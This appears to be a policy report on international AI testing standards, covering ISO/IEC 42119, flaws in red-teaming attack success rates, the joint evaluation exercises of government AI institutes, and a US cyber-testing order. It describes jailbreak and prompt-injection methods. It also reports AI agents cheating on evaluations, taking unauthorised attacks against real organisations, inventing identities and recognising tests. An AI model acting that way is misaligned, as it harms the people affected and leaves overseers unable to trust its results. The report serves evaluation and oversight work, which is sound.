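The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their rules on relevant international standards, unless a standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate goal, such as protecting health. A rule that follows the standard is also presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A government that invents its own test therefore takes a legal risk that it would avoid by copying ISO's.

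The WTO's Appellate Body applied this duty in 2002, when it ruled for Peru against the European Communities. The Communities had reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, although an international food standard allowed other species to carry the name with a qualifier such as "Pacific".

The effect on AI is less certain. The agreement covers goods, so it would apply to a medical scanner that contains AI but not clearly to an online chatbot. A country could also defend a stricter test by showing that the international one misses a danger the country wants to prevent. If an ISO test left out sabotage, a government worried about sabotage would have a reasonable argument for adding it.

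ISO and the IEC plan for their documents to enter national law. On the cover of a draft sent to members for a vote, ISO/IEC (2025) notes that members may have to judge drafts by their potential for use in national regulations. A technical specification may also count as an international standard under the WTO agreement, because the agreement's definition doesn't depend on the label a standards body uses.

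### The ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI

The series that could have these effects is ISO/IEC 42119. The table gives the latest status found for each part.

| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | How to apply existing software-testing standards to AI | Published in November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation, including formal methods, simulation and evaluation | Final vote stage in June 2026 |
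| 7 | Red teaming for all types of AI system | Approved project, still before the committee draft in August 2026 |
| 8 | Quality and safety of generative AI that takes text and returns text | Approved project with a working group draft in June 2026 |

Part 2 adapts ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a general series on software testing, to AI. Testers identify what could go wrong with a system and choose tests accordingly. For example, a bank that buys a model to assess loan applications would check the training data if it worried that they included too few rural customers, and would test the model's outputs if it worried that the model made more mistakes for some applicants than others. The contents list in ISO/IEC's final draft includes specialist tests for data quality and for AI models, and measures of how much of a system the tests have covered. The chapter on identifying risks is only about a page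 long, with a worked example in an annex, so the organisation doing the testing has to draw up much of the risk list itself.

Part 7 will give guidance on red teaming. In *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, the Serbian standards body ISS lists the project's topics as definitions, attack methods, planning, documentation, reporting and the place of red teaming in a system's life cycle. SC 42 registered the project on 15 April 2025 and shares the work with the subcommittee on software engineering, SC 7. The project was still at the first stage after approval in August 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*.

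Part 8 is the most relevant to chatbots. Singapore proposed it, and SmartCitiesWorld reports that it builds on testing frameworks that the country's media and technology regulator had already developed. Voting on the proposal closed on 10 June 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. A year later, ISO still had the project at the same early stage as Part 7, although a working group had prepared a draft.

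The full proposal, BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, argues that current assessments are fragmented and that developers want more consistency. It covers benchmarks and red teaming, which it treats as complementary. It limits red teaming to attacks through prompts, on the grounds that governments and companies mostly do it this way today. This excludes attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data. The proposal also rules out setting specific technical quantities, such as a minimum number of prompts.

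These choices came early, and scope is the hardest thing to change in an ISO committee. The proposal describes systems that answer questions, summarise documents, make recommendations or write code in response to a prompt. An agent that sends emails, edits files and works for hours can fail in ways that its written replies don't show, and Part 8 as scoped is poorly suited to those failures.

None of the published scopes in the series mentions deception, sabotage or loss of control. The Part 8 proposal names five risks: hallucination, toxic content, misinformation, bias and the disclosure of sensitive data. Hallucination is the closest to deception, but a test that counts false statements doesn't show whether a model stated something false to hide a failed task. The headings of Part 2 include no test designed for misalignment, though an organisation that listed sabotage as a risk could use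 the general process to plan one. Part 7 applies to all AI systems and covers identifying risks, so a red team could use it to look for sabotage, but its scope doesn't require the team to do so.

ISO also lists two other SC 42 documents on how people can supervise an AI system or take over from it. One, on the controllability of automated AI systems, has been published, and the other, on human oversight, is a final draft. A company could provide a well-designed off switch without testing whether its model would try to stop someone from using it.

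### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is not a model test

Companies can already get certified to another SC 42 standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It is a management-system standard, which sets out how an organisation should assign responsibilities for its AI work, assess risks, keep records and correct problems. An auditor checks whether the organisation has these arrangements and follows them.

A certificate is therefore weak evidence of how a particular model behaves. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) notes that ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess and treat AI risks but, like the main regulations, gives limited guidance on how to measure a concept such as fairness. Two certified companies could both list deception as a risk, yet one might run thousands of simulated tasks in which its model could lie about its work, while the other asks its model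 twenty questions about honesty. Both could have a documented process, a named person in charge and a record of the results.

Good management still makes serious testing more likely, since somebody has to decide to test and act on the results. The danger is that buyers will treat the management certificate as a substitute for testing. SC 42 has published requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, and Singapore runs an accreditation programme for the standard, but Parts 7 and 8 remain unfinished. A company that needs something to show its customers now will find a management certificate much easier to get than a result from an agreed model test.

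### What a red-teaming protocol fixes

A protocol sets the rules for a red-teaming exercise. For example, a bank might use one to test whether its customer-service chatbot would reveal private information.

- The goals are what the attackers try to make the system do. Here one goal might be to obtain another customer's balance.
- The attackers may be security experts, members of the public or other AI models. Each group tends to find different problems.
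- Access means what the attackers can see and change. They might have only the public chat window, or they might have a version of the model without its safety filters.
- Time and other resources include the hours, computing power and number of attempts available.
- The success criterion decides what counts as a failure of the system. The bank has to say whether revealing a customer's first name is enough, or only a full account number.

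In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) turned a longer list of this kind into a bank of questions for planning an exercise. In their case studies, crowdworkers typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task and tended to return to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, so harder attacks could go untested. Two exercises with other kinds of teams ran for six or seven months before the model's release. Both kinds of work are called red teaming, but only the longer kind is likely to find a failure that takes weeks of preparation.

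### Why attack success rates often can't be compared

Testers often reduce the results of a red-teaming exercise to an attack success rate. Despite its name, this is usually the share of goals the attackers achieve, not the share of attacks that work, and a tester may allow one attempt at each goal or hundreds.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain when two attack success rates can be compared. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on how the tester chooses goals, the attack conditions, the definition of success and the rule for combining attempts. If two exercises define this probability differently, comparing their results is like comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. Even when the definitions match, the measurements have to be accurate.

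An invented example shows how much results can depend on the number of attempts. Two models face the same 100 harmful requests. On each attempt, model X has a 1% chance of complying with each of 50 requests and a 50% chance with each of another 10, and it never complies with the other 40. Model Y has a 50% chance with each of 20 requests and never complies with the other 80. If complying once counts as failing a request, the expected failure rates are as follows.

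| Attempts per request | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 10% |
| 10 | 15% | 20% |
| 50 | 30% | 20% |
| 392 | 59% | 20% |

With one attempt, X looks nearly twice as safe as Y, but with 392 attempts, X looks almost three times worse. No fixed correction converts one column of results into the other, because the change depends on how each model's weaknesses are spread across the requests.

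The figure of 392 comes from a comparison in an earlier study, which Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. The study tested two ways of getting a version of Meta's Llama 2 model to answer harmful requests. The first method tried 49 different settings for generating text, with eight responses for each, and picked the most promising of the 392 responses. The second spent 500 steps refining a string of characters to add to the request, but produced only one response for scoring. The study reported success rates of 89% for the first method and 31% for the second. A request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time, so the comparison can't establish which method is better.

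Chouldechova and colleagues also tested simple repetition. They gave a smaller Llama 2 model 160 requests without any special attack, repeated each one 50 times with a setting that makes the model's wording more random, and got a harmful answer to 83% of them. In another study, the best of 17 sophisticated attacks reached 88% on this model, and many of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap means little, but a success rate that isn't clearly higher than repetition's is weak evidence that the attack itself helps.

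The grader can also distort the result. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the grader catches and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In an example from the paper, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. The grader catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first system, against 90% and 30% on the second. This kind of error occurs in practice. In one study, automated graders often mistook a harmless type of answer from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, and they rarely made that mistake with other models.

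Some test requests aren't harmful. One set that Chouldechova and colleagues examined includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the set's ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model that answers such questions will have a high attack success rate because its helpful answers are counted as successful attacks.

Even within one study, an average can hide the most useful finding. Galdon Clavell and colleagues use published results for an early version of GPT-4 that had seen a person's email address earlier in a conversation. The model never disclosed the address when simply asked, but it did so 51% of the time after one example of a model disclosing such information and 84% of the time after three. The average of 45% doesn't show that the protection works against a careless attacker and fails against a slightly more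 careful one.

Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, suggest repeating an exercise several times to get a more stable rate. Repetition reduces random variation but does not remove any differences in goals, attempts or grading.

The proposers of Part 8 want results that people can compare, but they don't want to prescribe quantities such as the number of prompts. Given these findings, two companies could follow the same document and still produce rates as different as those in the table. But a fixed number might become outdated, and a protocol suited to a bank's chatbot could be useless for a coding assistant. A reasonable compromise would be to require testers to publish their counting rule, report the grader's error rate for each system and keep detailed logs. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often leave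 out how they calculated a rate, and that they can rarely correct a comparison later without detailed records.

### The "security theater" criticism

Red teaming became popular with policymakers before anyone had agreed on these rules. A 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, mentioned it eight times but did not specify who should take part or what should happen after they found a problem. In response, Feffer and colleagues examined six early exercises, on systems such as GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and surveyed 104 research papers. They concluded that treating red teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater", a visible precaution that reassures people more than it protects them.

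Their evidence for weak accountability is fairly strong. Only three of the six exercises led to published, specific examples of harmful behaviour, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed what the testers found. None led the developer to withhold the model. This last finding is harder to interpret, because a developer may reasonably release a model after fixing a problem. The six cases also came from public reports, so they may not represent what companies did in private. In every case, red teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which is a good reason to keep doing it.

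*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes Microsoft's tests of more than 100 of its own products. The testers used an explicit framework of threats and attacked whole products as well as the models inside them. This approach addresses the complaint that red teams have no clear idea of what they are looking for. But the paper is Microsoft's account of its own work, so it can't show whether an outsider would have reached the same conclusions.

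*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes red teaming as a useful but small part of a larger set of tools, and argues that current practice focuses too much on technical flaws in models. For example, a team that spends a month trying to extract dangerous instructions from a chatbot may never notice that an employee has given the chatbot access to the company's payroll. Chouldechova and colleagues defend a more modest use of red teaming, which is to prove that a failure is possible. This requires only one example, not a success rate.

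Part 7 could supply some of what Feffer and colleagues found missing, since its scope includes shared definitions and procedures for documenting and reporting findings. It will probably have less effect on how developers act on those findings. A standard can require a red team to record that a model sabotaged a task, but whether the developer then delays the release will depend on a law, a contract or the developer's own policy.

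### ITU and the dispute over Chinese proposals

ITU gives governments and companies a more direct role than ISO does. It has 194 member states, and more than a thousand companies, universities and other organisations also take part. A company that joins can submit proposals in its own name. ITU's standards, called Recommendations, can also pass quickly on most technical subjects. Once a study group agrees on a text, a four-week comment period begins, and the Recommendation can take effect without another meeting if nobody raises a substantial objection.

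From 2018 to 2023, ITU and the World Health Organization ran a group that worked on shared methods for assessing medical AI, including systems that diagnose conditions from images. ITU has also issued a Recommendation on benchmarking the processors that run neural networks. These efforts help buyers compare accuracy or speed, but they don't test whether a model deceives its users.

ITU, ISO and the IEC coordinate to avoid writing competing standards. ISO circulates joint lists of new projects at the three organisations (ISO, 2026), and ITU has access to SC 42's documents because it is one of the committee's liaison organisations. This makes duplication easier to spot, but each body still approves its own texts under its own rules.

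The best-known dispute at ITU concerns surveillance. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported, citing leaked documents, that Chinese companies including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. Poorer countries often adopt ITU standards because they lack the resources to write their own, and critics feared they would adopt technical rules that favoured mass surveillance and the companies that sell it. Huawei's plan for a redesigned internet protocol, known as New IP, caused a similar dispute because opponents thought it would give governments more control over users. New IP didn't become an ITU standard, so a well-resourced proposal can still fail there.

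China has a large role in AI standards more generally. It is leading work on 78 international AI standards in areas such as data governance and human–computer interaction, according to *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准，涉及数据治理、人机交互等关键领域* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily* (南方都市报). That count doesn't show how many of the standards will pass, how much other countries will change them or how many concern testing. ANSI, an American body, runs SC 42's secretariat, but this administrative role doesn't amount to control over the text.

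The surveillance dispute shows that companies try to shape ITU standards in their own favour. It doesn't show that they have done so for tests of AI models, or that their tests would be worse than the alternatives. The fear that Chinese companies will use ITU to set the world's default tests for AI models therefore goes beyond this evidence. To confirm it, one would need to find an ITU Recommendation that sets such a test, trace its main choices to those companies, and show that regulators or buyers elsewhere rely on it.

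## Shared practice among government AI institutes

Government testing institutes can agree on guidance faster than an ISO committee. Ten public bodies that test advanced AI cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). They represent Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members discussed good practice for automated tests in December 2025 and published guidance about seven months later, in July 2026, while some ISO projects on AI have 36 months to finish. Testers and their customers do not have to follow the Network's guidance.

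The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, around the time of a meeting in San Diego. The members also changed the group's focus to the science of evaluation, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI still does a great deal of testing for dangerous behaviour, so the new focus doesn't mean that individual institutes stopped doing it. AISI is the Network's coordinator for 2026, which put it in charge of turning the members' discussions into written guidance.

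China is not a member, but the institutes still test Chinese models. The AI Security Institute's blog lists a joint British and American assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Foreign governments may therefore judge Chinese developers' models by methods that no Chinese institute helped to write.

### Three joint tests

Members have tested models together three times, mainly to learn how to test.

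| Date | Subject | Models | Languages | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | School mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge | Llama-3.1 405B | 14, in the general knowledge test only | US, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Harmful requests, with a separate strand on cybersecurity | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, for the harmful requests | 10 | Singapore, Japan, UK |
| July 2025 | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information by AI agents, with a separate strand on cybersecurity | Two unnamed models in each strand | 9, for fraud and leaks | Singapore, UK |

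The pilot in November 2024 used easy public benchmarks, which made it a good check on the testers. Teams from the US, the UK and Singapore each ran the same model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, giving it eight worked examples and asking it to reason step by step. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports scores of 96.4% for the American team, 94.8% for the British and 89.9% for the Singaporean.

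The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to two settings. One was the rule for extracting the final answer, since a program that extracts the wrong text will mark a correct solution wrong. The other was the limit on reasoning length, which can cut the model off before it finishes. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. If a government had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 95%, this model would have been exempt under Singapore's original score but not under the American one.

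The teams ran the model on two free software platforms, AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The published scores show how much results depend on the kind of settings such software often supplies. The scores are grouped by institute rather than platform, so they don't show whether switching platforms changes a result.

Debugging could not settle a similar disagreement over SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text. On a measure that combines the accuracy and completeness of answers, the American team scored the same model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3. The American team had written detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the other teams had given basic instructions. Each score is correct for the amount of elicitation used, but a reader who saw only the numbers could mistake the gap for a difference between models.

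### Harmful requests in ten languages

For the February 2025 exercise, members translated 699 English prompts from three public collections into nine languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Singapore ran the two models in every language. Another language model then classified each response as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language checked the classifications.

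*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that humans judged one model's responses acceptable 85.1% of the time and the other's 73.7%. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by as much as 31 percentage points. Surprisingly, both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages.

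The results on the automated judge are more useful for choosing a method. The judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, they disagreed because the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful help anyway, and the judge accepted the warning. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man at a given address. The model mentioned the legal and ethical issues but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge passed this response, and the human reviewer failed it.

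Translating the prompts also caused problems. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team, which reviewed the Cantonese responses with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind, pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016. Helping with the request was therefore harmless, and the item no longer measured what it was meant to measure.

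The figures come from a single run in each language, and most languages had only a few checkers, so small gaps mean little. All five categories cover requests that could lead to harm or attempts to get around the rules, not whether a model would deceive or sabotage a user who had done nothing wrong.

### Agents, tools and fraud

The July 2025 exercise came closer to that question because it tested agents, which can act as well as answer. Members prepared 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools, such as an email account or a file reader, in each of nine languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as retrieving another person's chat history. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to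 steal data or money. In the rest, nobody intended harm, but a careless agent could cause it. For example, the user asked the agent to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

Neither the developer nor the user intends for an agent to publish the password, so these tasks are the closest the Network has come to jointly testing for misalignment. But they mostly measure carelessness, and an agent that would never leak a password by accident might still lie about a failed task.

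One model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. Some of the failures involved no dangerous behaviour. On a task with no harmful request or hidden instruction, an agent also failed if it refused to help or couldn't use the tools, and about 30% of these harmless tasks in English ended that way. The overall pass rate therefore depends on both safety and skill, and a more skilful model could score better without being more cautious. Seah and colleagues suggest reporting a separate rate for each kind of situation. The sample is also small. If the 156 tasks are treated as a random sample, a pass rate of 46% in one language has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

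Automated judging was worse than in the language exercise. One judge disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Agents leave a long record of actions, and a judge can miss the action that matters. For example, some agents started on a harmful request and then stopped to ask the user for details. Humans counted this as partial compliance, but a judge sometimes passed it because the harm was incomplete.

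Some agents also noticed that the situation wasn't real. One applied for a social security number with an identity it had invented, then remarked that people should use such simulations responsibly. In English, the reviewers found at least two such cases with one model and five with the other. The agent might have refused in a real office, or it might have learned to describe any doubtful job as an exercise. These explanations have opposite implications for safety, and the test results don't show which is correct.

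### What changed the cyber scores

In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, the EU and Australia tested which settings affect a model's results. They gave two models the 40 professional-level tasks in the Cybench benchmark and 79 mostly easier ones in another, Intercode. They allowed ten attempts at each task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time.

The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's performance but not the other's. Uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. About half the Intercode tasks were solved on some attempts and failed on others, so a single run would have been unreliable.

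The Network found in 2025 that both models had mostly stopped improving before they reached 1 million tokens, and that doubling the token limit to 5 million barely helped. AISI later found that newer models kept making large gains up to 50 million. If the Network had turned its 2025 finding into a fixed limit, testers who followed it today would underestimate what an attacker could do. In its 2026 guidance, the Network sets no limit and refers testers to AISI's research.

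### Who designed the tests and who ran them

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published reports to see what each member did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the main tests and built the tools for analysing them. Australia ran its own tests in both of the larger exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU did so in the agent exercise. The reports don't record Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises.

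Kenya's role grew. Its staff reviewed the Kiswahili responses in the language exercise, and in the agent exercise they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring guide. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so some of the people best placed to notice their errors had little control over the grading.

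This could simply be a sensible division of labour. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that public reports may leave out some of the participants' work and that Canada, a rich country with a similar role, may have preferred it. Their evidence still bears on how a default forms. A member that contributes test items to someone else's framework can add a neglected kind of fraud to the tests, but has less say over which categories of harm to test and what counts as a failure.

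Smaller projects can share control more evenly. In June 2026 Singapore and South Korea published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. It follows up on the agent exercise with 12 routine office tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, and combines scenarios, tools and scoring criteria from both institutes. Adan and colleagues found no further exercise by the whole Network as of October 2026.

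### The February 2026 consensus

After the San Diego meeting, the members published eight points of agreement. They agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing before they start and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Evaluators should also match the amount of elicitation to the purpose of the test, check the quality of their results, and make each test strong enough to support wider conclusions. They should report each evaluation separately, state the main findings in plain language, and consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

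Much of this follows from the joint exercises. The teams found the GSM8K error only because they shared their code and read the transcripts. Readers need to know how much work went into the prompts to interpret the SQuAD2.0 scores.

The agreement covers how to run and report a test, but not which risks to test for or what score should lead to action. An evaluator could follow all eight points while testing only a harmless skill such as arithmetic. Members even left open whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Some outside evaluators start with one, while others use public benchmarks that measure no particular danger.

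### The July 2026 best-practice document

The Network completed its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in time for a meeting in Seoul. The guidance is for third-party evaluators (organisations that test models they didn't develop), particularly newcomers. It covers tests graded by a program or another language model and assumes that the evaluator will use existing tests instead of writing new ones.

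The document builds on NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. The Network takes three design principles from the draft: results should be comparable, the test should resemble real use as far as is practical, and the cost should be reasonable. It also refers readers to the draft for details on setting objectives, selecting benchmarks, adjusting a model's settings and writing the code. NIST had released the draft for public comment and could still revise it, so the shared guidance depends on a text that one member controls.

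Suppose a hospital hires an evaluator to find out whether a model can answer nurses' questions about medicines. Under the guidance, the evaluator first writes down the purpose of the test and defines the skill precisely. They then survey public benchmarks, many of which come with Inspect or Moonshot. They read some of the questions and check whether the test is saturated, whether the model may have seen the answers in training, and whether the questions resemble those that nurses ask.

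The evaluator next divides the questions into three groups. With 500 questions, the Network's rule of thumb is to study about five closely, use 350 to 400 to improve the prompt and settings, and keep the other 100 to 150 untouched until the final run. Adjusting the prompt on the same questions that produce the final score can make a model look better than it is, and the Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

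The pilot had exposed a difficulty in comparing two models. The Network says scoring should always be identical, but prompts can differ. If the hospital wants to know which model works better with its existing prompt, the evaluator should give both models that prompt. If it wants to know the best each model can do, a separate prompt for each may be fairer.

After a small trial run, the evaluator runs the full test, keeps complete logs and reads a sample of the transcripts, partly to catch cheating, such as a model looking up the answers online or disabling a test that its code would fail. The evaluator should also report any sign that the model recognised that it was being tested. The Network warns that the absence of such signs proves little, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and measuring this unspoken evaluation awareness is still a research problem.

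The document acknowledges that automated grading can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable", so testers may measure whatever is easy to mark. For example, a hospital may care most about whether a model indicates when it is unsure, but a multiple-choice test of drug facts is much easier to score. The Network recommends treating automation as a deliberate choice and comparing the automated grades with human ones on a representative sample. The joint exercises suggest how important this check is, because the automated judges for the agent tasks disagreed with people up to two times in five.

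### What the guidance leaves out

The Network lists several kinds of testing that the guidance does not cover, and says that it may address them later:

- propensity evaluations
- red teaming and tests of safeguards, including automated counts of refusals
- evaluations of agents
- human uplift studies
- assessments that need specialist expertise
- open-world evaluations, a newer kind of test that the document describes as an emerging field

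The guidance also leaves out how to build a new test and how to interpret the results. It therefore covers only the middle steps of an evaluation, from choosing a benchmark to recording a score, and leaves others to list the risks, set the threshold and make the decision.

The Network's two larger exercises mostly fall outside this scope because one tested safeguards and the other tested agents. Only the pilot, which tested school mathematics and reading comprehension, closely matches the work the guidance describes.

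There is a good case for starting with automated capability tests, which need few resources and which the Network expects to be among the first that a new evaluator runs. Many of the lessons also apply to alignment tests. A test for sabotage, for example, also needs a clear definition, repeated runs and a reliable grader. Careful capability testing can also uncover misalignment by accident. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In another case, agents in a routine cyber test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. An evaluator who follows the Network's advice to read transcripts is more likely to notice such behaviour than one who records only the score.

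The opposite worry is that a starting point can become a default. A new testing company that follows the guidance will hire people who can run benchmarks, buy benchmarking software and build up a record of scores. Its customers may then ask for a test done "to Network best practice" without reading the list of exclusions, and they would get a capability score but learn nothing about the model's propensities. When guidance on propensity evaluations appears, the company might have to retrain staff and persuade customers to pay for an unfamiliar kind of result.

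Propensity evaluations are new, and evaluators have few ready-made ones to choose from. This explains the omission better than the emphasis on automation does, because propensity evaluations can be compatible with automation. AISI largely automated the grading in its test for sabotage of safety research. The shortage of ready-made tests is a fair reason to put off writing detailed instructions, but a short section on when a capability score can't be used to answer the customer's question would already have been possible.

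The members do recognise alignment as a subject for evaluation. The Canadian institute's companion post, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, lists it among the things evaluations typically assess, alongside a model's capabilities and safeguards. The post also warns that overly rigid standardisation could encourage developers to game the tests. But the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the next round of guidance will give particular attention to "agentic capabilities". That guidance would fill a large gap but could still omit how agents tend to behave.

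So far, the first reading fits the facts better. The guidance is only a few months old, it states its exclusions openly, and there is no good evidence that buyers or regulators already treat it as sufficient. The second reading would become more convincing if contracts began to require the guidance while the Network still offered nothing on propensity evaluations.

### American and British accounts of the Network's purpose

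The US and UK governments described the Network within a day of each other in February 2026 and gave different reasons for taking part. The UK's AISI aims to "build trust and support confident adoption" of AI across borders, industries and languages. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the American institute takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

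That institute, part of NIST, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was the US AI Safety Institute when the Network began and had been renamed CAISI by the San Diego meeting. Its domestic work includes guidelines on the security of AI systems and help for companies that develop voluntary standards.

Neither statement mentions misalignment. The two aims are compatible in practice, since a British bank and an American official may both want test results that other countries accept. But they could still lead to different choices, because a government concerned with adoption has reason to help many small companies run basic tests well, while one concerned with foreign influence has more reason to care who wrote the method.

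According to the American account, the content of the consensus also reflects many of CAISI's existing efforts, including the draft that became NIST AI 800-2. This claim is self-interested but plausible, because the Network's guidance cites the draft throughout. The US took no part in the July 2025 exercise, but the testers still used an American version of Cybench. The US seems to have gained lasting influence here by writing an early draft and sharing working software, without doing much joint testing, as Büthe and Mattli's research on standards committees would suggest.

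### AISI's October 2026 priorities

AISI has since begun a separate effort aimed at the companies that build the most capable models. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 12 October, follows the British prime minister's commitment to work towards principles and standards for developing such systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI plans to work out good practice with the developers and hopes the results could later inform formal technical standards, but it says it doesn't want to impose requirements. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the publication as guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate their models.

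If this works, government institutes would have a way into the ISO process described earlier. A standards committee that received a tested procedure that several large developers already use could adopt much of it instead of starting from an outline. The developers would then have shaped the procedure before consumer groups or other countries saw a draft.

AISI's reasons for the work are closely related to misalignment. It argues that AI progress has outpaced some of the practices for overseeing advanced systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. For example, a model could sabotage safety research inside the company developing it, and an outside test just before release would come too late to prevent this. AISI also has recent examples to draw on. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more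 often than earlier OpenAI models did. In October it published an investigation of alignment failures in an incident during its own testing, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued the same type of attack.

Better oversight would not by itself make tests for misalignment part of the default. A company can monitor its agents closely and stop them when they misbehave without measuring how often they try to deceive or sabotage. Monitoring may prevent more harm in the short run, but a regulator or customer who wants to know whether the next model is more inclined to sabotage than the last needs a propensity evaluation run on both models under similar conditions. A standard would have to require one explicitly.

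## The United States: a classified test for cyber capability

The most important American test of advanced AI is classified, and it covers only the danger of cyberattacks. President Donald Trump ordered it on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the order was prompted by Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability the company had announced in April.

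### How the order works

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up a four-step process.

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in advanced cyber operations. They consult NIST and White House officials.
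2. Officials set a threshold on this benchmark. A model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination after consulting several other officials.
3. A developer may volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They might include a power company that wants to find its own weak points before attackers have the same model.

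The 30-day window comes before release to the partners, so the public may wait longer. Gizmodo reported in June that an earlier draft had a 90-day window.

Because the threshold is classified, a developer can't work out for itself whether its model qualifies. It has to ask the agencies, which share their assessments "as appropriate". The order also doesn't specify what should happen if officials find a model too dangerous to release, and it expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. As written, the order wouldn't stop a developer from releasing a model after learning that it can break into banks' computer systems.

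The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, writes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the process could miss a danger if major developers decline to take part, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short. The America First Policy Institute points out another gap. The review applies to models that a company plans to release, so a company could keep a stronger model for its own use without showing it to anyone. The institute wants companies to disclose any system above the benchmark's level, whatever its stage of development. This gap matters for misalignment because a model used only inside a company can still sabotage the company's work.

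### What has become public since

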